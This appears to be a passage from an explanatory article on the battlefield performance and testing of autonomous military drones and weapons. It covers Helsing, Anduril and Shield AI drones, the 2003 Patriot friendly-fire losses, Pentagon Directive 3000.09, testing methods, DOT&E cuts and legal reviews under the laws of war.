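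The reports describe several unrelated problems. Three people told *Bloomberg* that mechanical trouble with the launch catapult had affected the results. The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues* reports that some drones also lacked software components for midcourse navigation, visual target acquisition and terminal guidance, which steers the drone in the last part of its flight. Near the front, jamming repeatedly cut the link to the operators.

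Jamming is the only one of these problems that requires an opponent. A faulty catapult could also fail on a German test range, and an inspector could discover missing software without flying the drone. Fixes for these two problems should last, but a fix for jamming works only until the opponent finds a way around it.

Suppose 25 of an army's 100 drones launch and 60% of those hit their targets, for a total of 15 hits. Repairing the catapult so that 95 launch raises the total to 57. If better jamming then cuts the hit rate from 60% to 20%, the total falls to 19. An observer who saw only the rise from 15 to 19 might conclude that the repair had hardly helped, but without it there would be only five hits.

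According to The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*, Helsing disputed much of the report, rejected the claim that many HX-2 drones failed at take-off, and called Bloomberg's main source "unapproved and unverified". A German ministry spokeswoman confirmed that the ministry's management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. In Chomsky's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*, the company says that more than six Ukrainian units had asked for the drone and that one had requested over 1,000 more after frontline testing. It also claims hit rates at or close to 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

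A hit rate near 100% and a launch rate of 25% can both be correct. If crews prepare 100 drones, 25 launch and all 25 hit, the hit rate is 100% of launched drones but 25% of prepared ones. The number of attempts also matters, because one launch in four attempts is much weaker evidence of a 25% launch rate than 25 in 100.

Later reports are more favourable, though not uniformly. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a visit to a Ukrainian crew testing the HX-2 near Pokrovsk in March. The drone didn't take off at first, and a soldier said this had happened before with the model, according to Fakti.bg's *German drones for Ukraine*, a translation of the report. Bad weather then ended the mission, but on the next flight the drone hit a Russian truck. The crew's commander told DW that the HX-2, like most drones, was vulnerable to electronic warfare. Helsing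 said the drone had not flown often enough at the front for a basic assessment.

By October 2026, a defence industry source was claiming that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025, according to *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026). The launch problem has probably eased, because that many missions would be hard to fly with three in four launches failing, unless crews had far more drones than they needed. But the claim includes no success rate. *ВСУ подтвердили использование немецких барражирующих боеприпасов HX-2*, on the Russian website VPK.name, attributes a mission success rate of up to 70% to the *New York Times*, but doesn't say how many missions that covers. The trade publication Defense Express warned that the October claims are difficult to verify independently, according to 24 Канал's *Альтернатива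 Starlink чи маркетинг*.

Germany has continued to test the HX-2. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that the drone completed live-warhead trials in mid-November, but that Germany's firm orders so far cover only the qualification stage.

### Crashes and jamming at Anduril and Shield AI

In November 2025, two Altius drones made by Anduril crashed in separate US Air Force tests in Florida, with no opponent involved. One nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground and the other spiralled down, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Anduril called the crashes isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours.

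Test crashes alone are weak evidence against a drone, since engineers learn a design's limits by pushing it until it fails. But Anduril had described the Altius as ready for battle, and total flight hours don't show that it was. Reuters could not determine how many Altius flights had failed, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate from these figures.

Evidence from Ukraine bears more directly on battlefield use. Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because they lost communication and missed their targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. The title of that report, *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), quotes Anduril's reply. The company maintains that its drones have hit many valuable Russian targets. Britain has since paid for more Altius drones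 through an international fund, and its Defence Ministry says the Ukrainian Navy is satisfied with them.

Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost drones, which are small reconnaissance helicopters, to Ukraine near the start of the war. Four people told Reuters that the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare, and one of them said that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and jammed satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that everyone had problems with jamming at first. It redesigned the drone and delivered the new version, Ghost X, to the front in December 2023.

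A drone can become better at resisting an opponent and still have ordinary faults. Anduril says Ghost X solved the earlier problems and later met performance standards in US government tests of electronic warfare. In January 2025, a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed during a US Army exercise in Germany. Anduril attributes the crash to a rotor fault, which it says it has fixed. An army spokesman praised the drone's performance in several climates but said its power management in extreme cold needed work.

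Anduril says in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that one army brigade flew Ghost X nearly 400 times and "performed 300 percent more effectively" than units without it. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the army measured and whether the units were otherwise similar.

The V-BAT, a drone made by another American company, Shield AI, also shows that a drone can work under jamming and still crash often. In August 2024, Ukrainian forces used it to find Russian air-defence systems about 100 km behind the front while satellite navigation and communications were jammed, the company told Janes. Ukrainian rocket artillery then destroyed the systems. The V-BAT crashed more than 50 times in 18 months, according to Reuters' *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a $13bn Silicon Valley military startup* (2026). Shield AI replied that mishaps are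 common for such drones and that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. If that total includes the flights that crashed, the V-BAT crashed on average at least once every 360 hours during those 18 months, and more often if it flew many of the hours before then.

### The Patriot friendly-fire losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

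In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The Patriot's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were broad because they covered such missiles in general, not the specific threat expected from Iraq. The Tornado also did not answer the battery's electronic identification request, probably because of a fault on board. The Patriot crew had a limited view of other air traffic because the battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment.

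The crew had about one minute to decide, and its training stressed fast reactions and trust in the system. According to the inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a missile. The threat of attack influenced the decision even though Iraqi forces had done nothing to deceive the radar.

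In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. The batteries had successfully engaged all nine ballistic missiles they fired at. But the coalition had also flown about 41,000 aircraft sorties near as many as 60 batteries. This created millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could cost lives. The board also criticised the batteries' largely automatic way of operating, which was designed for heavy missile attacks, although they faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

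The board said exercises had already shown that the electronic identification system performed poorly. A score for intercepting missiles would not have shown this weakness, because it doesn't count friendly aircraft that the battery mistakes for missiles.

### An Air Force target recogniser that was confidently wrong

In December 2021, the news site Defense One reported an example from Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer. An experimental recogniser had learned to find a single missile in images taken at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which showed several missiles from almost directly overhead. The recogniser was right perhaps 25% of the time but was 90% confident in its answers.

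An analyst who believed that confidence would expect 10 wrong answers in 100 and get 75. This is worse than low accuracy alone, since people use the stated confidence to decide which answers to check. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The 25% is only a rough figure because it comes from his remarks rather than a published test, but the robot-arm tests described earlier also showed large drops in performance after a change of viewpoint.

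The changes of angle that this recogniser failed on were accidental, and accidental changes affect only some images. An opponent who discovered the weakness could try to make every image unfamiliar.

### Whether onboard autonomy narrows the gap

A drone that can finish its mission alone doesn't need a radio link all the way to the target, so it should be less vulnerable to jamming. Some evidence from Ukraine suggests that it is. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The lower range is close to Anduril's figure of 10–15% for many drones under heavy electronic warfare early in the war.

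The improvement is large enough that autonomy probably had some effect. But the estimate doesn't come from a controlled comparison, in which the same crews fly both kinds of drone at similar targets on the same days. Armies may give the newer drones to their best crews, and Russian forces had had less time to adapt to those drones.

Some apparent evidence of the HX-2's autonomy is about which radio link it uses. The industry source told Rozouvan that the drone can hit targets near Donetsk that others can't reach because Russia jams Starlink, the satellite internet service, there. The source credited the HX-2's independence from Starlink, which leaves the user in "complete control". According to 24 Канал, the drone has its own closed control channel, whose characteristics are undisclosed. Its successes near Donetsk may therefore show that Russia hasn't learned to jam this channel, and are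 little evidence of how well the drone works without a control channel.

Helsing's test in Portugal in autumn 2026 is more relevant to navigation. The company told Rozouvan that the HX-2 achieved a "100% strike rate" over three weeks, including against moving targets, with satellite navigation completely jammed until impact. If so, the drone can navigate without satellites. But the account doesn't include the number of strikes, and a jammer on a training ground doesn't adapt to the drone the way an army would.

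The crew near Pokrovsk said the HX-2 can pick out a target and, once the pilot confirms it, complete the attack on its own. The commander told DW that the drone can't detect whether a target has already been destroyed, so it may attack a wreck that another drone hit the day before. The pilot can catch this mistake, but only while the link still works. Autonomy therefore shortens the time in which jamming can disrupt an attack but doesn't eliminate it, which may be why the commander still considered the drone vulnerable.

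Whether such a drone does better than a piloted one depends on both the link and the software. Suppose a piloted drone's link lasts until the target in 30% of flights, and the pilot then hits the target 90% of the time, for an overall success rate of 27%. A partly autonomous drone needs the link only until the pilot confirms the target, and the link lasts that long in 70% of flights. If the software then hits the target 80% of the time, the overall rate is 56%. But if smoke or decoys reduce the software's hit rate to 30%, the overall rate falls to 21%. In this example, the partly autonomous drone does better if its software hits the target more than about 39% of the time (27 divided by 70).

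An opponent who sees jamming lose its effect has a reason to invest in decoys and camouflage instead, so the recognition software's hit rate should fall over time. This is a prediction, and the reports from Ukraine so far contain much better evidence about jamming than about decoys. Fibre-optic drones avoid both radio jamming and dependence on recognition software because the pilot sees and steers through the cable, but they have to drag the cable, and its connectors have to stay clean.

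Success rates also leave out the consequences of failed attacks. A piloted drone that loses its link usually misses, but one whose software picks the wrong object may hit a civilian vehicle or friendly soldiers. Similarly, a Tornado's crew died after the Patriot classified their aircraft as a missile. Without the pilot's confirmation, the HX-2 would depend less on its radio link, but nobody could stop it from attacking something its software had mistaken for a target.

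## Testing autonomous systems for use in war

Armies try to find such mistakes before troops have to rely on a weapon. They reproduce jamming, smoke and decoys on test ranges and in simulators, and some try out new weapons at the front. An opponent who studies the weapon and changes tactics is hardest to reproduce, because testers have only the equipment and intelligence they already hold.

### Developmental and operational testing

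*Developmental testing* checks whether a system works as its designers intended. Engineers might measure how far a drone flies, how well it navigates without satellite signals and how often its software recognises a tank. *Operational testing* checks whether ordinary troops can use the system to carry out a mission under realistic conditions.

A drone can work as designed and still do badly in operational tests because its crew makes mistakes. If a launch takes 12 steps and tired soldiers get each step right 98% of the time, they will get all 12 right in only 78% of launches. The manufacturer's engineers, if they get each step right 99.9% of the time, will get all 12 right in almost 99% of launches.

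When software takes over an operator's decisions, testers also have to examine those decisions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that responsibility for safety then shifts from the user to the designers, developers and testers. It adds that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often vague or untestable, and that nobody knows how "black box" components will perform in situations the testers didn't try.

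The Pentagon has a separate manual for operational tests, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). It requires test data that developers never see, so they can't tune a target recogniser to the test, and the data must include cases unlike the training data. But the manual excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature. ANYmal's walking controllers and the racing drone Swift were both trained with reinforcement learning, so the manual would not cover a weapon whose controller was trained the same way.

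### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers both autonomous weapons, which select targets themselves, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get operator input before continuing.

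A jammer with fixed settings poorly represents an adversary that adapts. If testers jam one radio band, a drone may switch to another and succeed in 90% of flights, but a real opponent would notice and jam the other band too. A better test would let the jamming crew study the first flights and try again. The directive's policy statement does not specify how many such rounds are enough.

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive said that testing and training would "ensure" this performance. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, called the newer wording "a softer requirement" in notes the center published in 2023. The newer wording is also more realistic, because no finite number of trials can ensure that a weapon will work. But "sufficient" means little without a number, and the directive leaves an under secretary to oversee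 how minimum thresholds are set.

Three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it before troops receive it. A modified version needs new approval if its software, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. The military services also have to watch for changes in the weapon or its environment that call for more tests. The policy therefore allows for test results going out of date, but an opponent may change a jammer within weeks, and it isn't clear that an unmodified weapon would then need new approval.

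Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior approvals, as are some operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption for defensive systems would probably cover a battery like the Patriots that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons still have to be tested. Horowitz, a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the directive doesn't cover laboratory work or early field experiments.

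Which category a weapon falls into can depend on how it is ordered to be used rather than how it is built. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but wait for an operator's decision before they attack. Testers who try only the mode with an operator learn little about how the drones would perform if ordered to attack without one. However, the fuller text in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires commanders to use a weapon in a manner consistent with its testing and approval.

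The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to June 5, so the update was due by September 3. In late July, Just Security described it as still pending. The memorandum also called for standard test methods and defined robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which is a more demanding standard than good performance within the operating domain.

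Testing may soon have to replace some human judgement. A revised targeting doctrine from April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If that changes and people only monitor, they will have less chance to catch the software's mistakes before an attack begins.

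### Methods for reproducing combat

The Department of Defense's guidebook covers nearly 30 methods, including domain randomisation and run-time assurance, which engineers also use for civilian robots. Six others address wartime conditions more directly.

*Live, virtual and constructive testing* mixes real and simulated forces in one exercise. "Live" means real people with real equipment, "virtual" means real people in simulators, and "constructive" means forces that a computer generates and controls. A real drone might fly over a range while software surrounds it with fifty simulated drones and feeds simulated radar signals to its computer. In a related method called Open-Air Battle Shaping, software calculates whether a simulated missile would have hit a real aircraft and, if so, removes the aircraft from the fight. The US Air Force and Navy have demonstrated this method, according to *Test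 and Evaluation Resources*, part of the fiscal 2024 report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office.

Mixed exercises are good at reproducing scale, such as a massed attack or crowded radio channels, without destroying anything. They can't reproduce physical effects that nobody has modelled. Simulated smoke won't leave soot on a real lens, and a simulated jammer disrupts a drone only in the ways the simulation's programmers thought of.

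In *adversarial testing*, a team tries to make the system fail. They may jam its signals, feed it false positions, set out decoys or repaint vehicles. This comes closest to an adaptive opponent because the team can learn from each attempt, but it has far less time than an enemy army. Suppose there are 20 possible tricks, the drone is vulnerable to two, and the team has time to try eight, chosen at random. The team will miss both weaknesses 35% of the time. It will also miss any trick that depends on equipment it has never seen.

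In *boundary testing*, software chooses test conditions to find the edge between success and failure. Suppose a drone keeps its radio link with a jammer 10 km away and loses it at 2 km. The software sets the next trial at 6 km, halfway between, and if the link holds there, it sets the following one at 4 km, and so on. Five trials narrow the edge down to a 250-metre range, while testing every 250 metres would take 31. A real link fails partly at random near the edge, so engineers have to repeat each trial several times.

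Using software to vary test conditions until a system fails works well for stressors that vary by degree, such as jamming strength, wind or the thickness of smoke. But the distance at which a jammer makes the system fail holds only for that kind of jammer. In open terrain, a jammer with four times the power has the same effect from twice as far away, so a failure distance of 4 km becomes 8 km. Engineers can calculate that change, but not the effect of a new jamming technique or an unfamiliar decoy, because neither is among the variables the software can adjust.

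Testers also need to know why a system failed. *Cognitive instrumentation* records its internal processing, such as what it detected, which actions it considered and which it chose. A drone that misses a truck may have lost sight of it in smoke, chosen a decoy, or picked the right target and flown badly. These failures look the same from the ground but need different repairs. The recordings can also show that a system succeeded for the wrong reason. A recogniser that finds tanks by the tracks they leave in mud will do well until the ground dries or the opponent makes false tracks by dragging something heavy across a field.

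Such records are most useful against decoys and camouflage, though people can't always find an understandable reason in the numbers inside a neural network. The records are also hard to get in combat, because jamming that cuts the control link may also cut the data link, and an attack drone destroys its own recorder when it hits.

With *task-based certification*, an army approves a system for one task at a time. It might approve a drone to follow roads by day, later to follow them at night, and only then to pick out vehicles. This helps when missions change, because commanders can see which tasks are supported by evidence. But a certificate stops being valid once the opponent changes the conditions. Tasks can also interfere with each other. A drone certified to dodge missiles and to find targets may lose track of its position while dodging and then search the wrong village.

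*Post-acceptance testing* continues after the army has taken delivery, so it can measure how well the weapon works against what the opponent is doing now. Suppose a drone hit 70% of its targets when the army accepted it, and the army investigates whenever 10 or fewer flights in a batch of 20 succeed. If the hit rate hasn't changed, about 5% of batches will score that low by chance. If new jamming has cut the hit rate to 40%, 87% of batches will. Crews have to record every flight, including those in which the drone vanishes, and the army learns of the weakness only after missions have failed.

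Some American projects may not get this monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten military AI projects. Three of the ten officials it surveyed didn't know whether their projects would be monitored continuously in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were still at an early stage.

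### Ranges without enough jammers

Most of these methods need something that behaves like the opponent's equipment. The DOT&E report concluded that no American test range had enough radio emitters and stand-ins to reproduce the radar, GPS and data-link jammers of a comparably equipped opponent.

Some of the stand-ins also behave differently from the real systems. Most radar emulators transmit an enemy radar's signals but don't reproduce how it processes the returning echoes or protects itself from jamming. In robotics terms, they run in open loop, so jamming one doesn't show whether the real radar would have recovered. In torpedo tests, the US Navy used American countermeasures, which work differently from foreign ones.

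Simulations can't easily reproduce current threats, because threats develop faster than detailed models of them can be built. If a model takes 18 months to build and check, and an opponent changes a jammer every six months, the finished model is three versions behind. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated.

Ranges also often can't record all the radio signals in a test, according to DOT&E, so engineers may see that a system did badly without finding out why. Aviation rules sometimes prevent the military from jamming or faking GPS on several ranges at once. DOT&E was arguing for more money, so it had reason to stress the shortages, but its examples are specific.

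Companies outside the traditional arms industry have even less access. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, said in July 2025 that makers of commercial drones had little access to realistic jamming. Their drones may fly well in every test available to them and first encounter strong jamming in a war. NSPM-11 calls for a new AI test range, but the range is part of a plan for computing resources and depends on funding, so it may not include any jammers.

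### The 2025 cuts to the test office

On May 28, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. In his memo, he called some of the office's functions redundant and estimated that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

The army, navy and air force run most operational tests through their own agencies. DOT&E approves the plans for major programmes and judges the results. Its independence matters because a service that has spent years on a weapon has an interest in seeing it pass.

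The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 also requires DOT&E to oversee standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, assess whether weapons under its oversight have met them, and set standards for collecting data after the weapons enter service. With half the staff and no contractors, the office will probably have to examine fewer programmes or examine them less closely. The services' agencies could take over some of the work, but they could not provide an independent check on themselves. It would be hard to link any particular failure in battle to the cuts, because the cause would be a missing test or a weak result that nobody questioned.

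Other oversight is also thin. In 2023, the Pentagon division that teaches its guidelines for responsible AI was authorised to hire ten people, but it had filled three of those posts by February 2026, KJZZ reports.

### Testing at the front

Supporters of rapid fielding argue that developers learn more from combat than from any test range. Ukraine has built programmes around this idea. Under *Test in Ukraine*, which the state-backed defence technology organisation Brave1 announced in July 2025, foreign companies send weapons, train Ukrainian crews online and receive reports on how the weapons performed. At the front, the weapons face real jamming and an opponent who adapts. Anduril redesigned its Ghost drone after the first model struggled there.

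American policy has moved in the same direction. In autumn 2026, Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare to deal with an acquisition system that can't keep up with technology, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). In a memo signed on September 28, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials must also reuse other organisations' test results for commanders who face the same threat, and issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests suggest low or manageable risk. Time-limited approvals suit weapons whose test results go out of date. Reusing results is riskier, because jamming may be quite different on two fronts that face the same type of drone.

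Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen," according to the aggregator Puresource News. CNAS warned in March 2025 that rushed systems would fail in battle.

The reported failures of the HX-2 and the Altius in Ukraine seem to support the warning, but they don't show that more of the usual testing would have helped. If the HX-2 did as well on test ranges as Helsing claims, a hundred more flights there would have added little. A few flights against strong jamming, with ordinary soldiers launching the drones, would have been far more informative.

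Delaying a weapon to test it can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new counter-drone weapon would save three soldiers a week, but might have a hidden fault that would kill 60 people before anyone corrected it. During ten weeks of testing, 30 soldiers would die whom the weapon could have saved, so even a test certain to find the fault is worthwhile only if the fault is more than 50% likely. One week of testing aimed at this fault would mean three such deaths, and is worthwhile if the fault is more than 5% likely. An army under attack therefore has good reason to run short tests for the worst failures first. A country at peace loses few or no lives by waiting, so Ukraine's reasons for haste don't automatically apply to it.

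This calculation counts all deaths alike, so it doesn't show who bears the risk. If a drone fails to launch, the soldiers who relied on it are exposed, but they can report the fault and may be able to switch to another weapon. If its software directs it to attack a civilian car, the people inside had no choice about taking that risk. Rapid fielding is easier to defend for a reconnaissance drone, or for one whose most likely failure is a miss, than for a weapon that picks its own targets near civilians.

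Combat data are also weaker evidence than they look. Imagine two identical drones, one of which is sold as an improved model. Skilled crews hit 60% of their targets with either drone, and average crews hit 30%. If skilled crews fly 80% of the missions with the "new" drone and 20% of those with the old one, the "new" drone will hit 54% of its targets and the old one 36%. The 18-point difference comes entirely from the crews. An army could avoid this problem by assigning drones to crews at random, but few commanders would do so during a battle.

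Frontline reports are much better at revealing problems than at measuring how often systems fail. A single crew can establish that a new jammer blocks a certain frequency, but calculating a hit rate requires knowing how every flight ended. Crews can rarely inspect targets behind enemy lines, so combat data may miss mistaken attacks on civilians more often than other failures.

### Legal reviews and unpredictable weapons

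Before an army uses a new weapon, its lawyers have to judge whether troops could use it lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires this of the states that have joined it. The United States hasn't joined, but its Directive 3000.09 (copy in AGORA) requires legal reviews when the military acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

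Lawyers who review a weapon ask whether the law bans it outright, and whether troops can use it as intended while distinguishing civilians from military targets and avoiding excessive harm to civilians. The second answer depends mostly on the soldier when the weapon is a rifle, but if the weapon selects targets, it also depends on the software, so the lawyers need test results. They need to know how often the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and in what light, weather and traffic, which can't be measured on a test range without buses.

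Hegseth's counter-drone memo calls for legal reviews within ten days of receiving the required information, ExecutiveGov reports. Ten days may be enough for a net gun whose effects are well understood, but it leaves almost no time to order further trials if the test data omit an important condition.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, doubts that reviews can solve the problem for every weapon. In a 2021 position, it argued that the law requires commanders to judge whether a particular attack will be lawful, so they must be able to foresee the weapon's effects reasonably well. In its view, commanders can't do this with some autonomous weapons, however careful they are, because nobody can adequately predict what will trigger an attack or explain it afterwards. The ICRC therefore wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those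 that target people, and to limit the targets, duration, area and situations of use for the rest.

Distribution shift makes this argument stronger. Artillery shells don't land exactly where the crew aims, but the crew knows how widely they scatter. A recogniser's error rate can jump when the camera angle changes, as happened with the US Air Force's experimental software, and an opponent may cause such a change on purpose. A commander who knows only the test result then can't reliably estimate the error rate for a particular attack.

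The United States and several allies prefer rules based on existing law, with testing, training and limits on use, to a ban on all autonomous weapons. They can argue that no weapon is perfectly predictable, and that the law already forbids attacks whose effects can't be limited as it requires. Limits on use also reduce harm when the test result is wrong. Suppose two civilian vehicles an hour pass through the area where a weapon is active, and tests show that its software wrongly attacks 5% of them. At that rate, it would attack an average of one civilian vehicle over ten hours, or 0.1 with a one-hour limit. If the true error rate is 50%, it would attack an average of ten over ten hours, or one with the one-hour limit.

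The limits work only if commanders know who is in the area. Traffic may rise from two vehicles an hour to 200 when a town starts to flee, perhaps because of the same attack. It can also be unclear whether a weapon is still within its limits. Just Security describes an army sending a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks nearby, some of which may never have belonged to the formation.

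Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. A growing number of states and organisations want international regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The ICRC's proposals overlap with the directive, since the ICRC also wants limits on time, area and targets for the weapons it would allow. But when tests can't show how a weapon will behave in the conditions of its next attack, the ICRC would prohibit it, while the directive leaves senior officials to decide how much confidence is enough.
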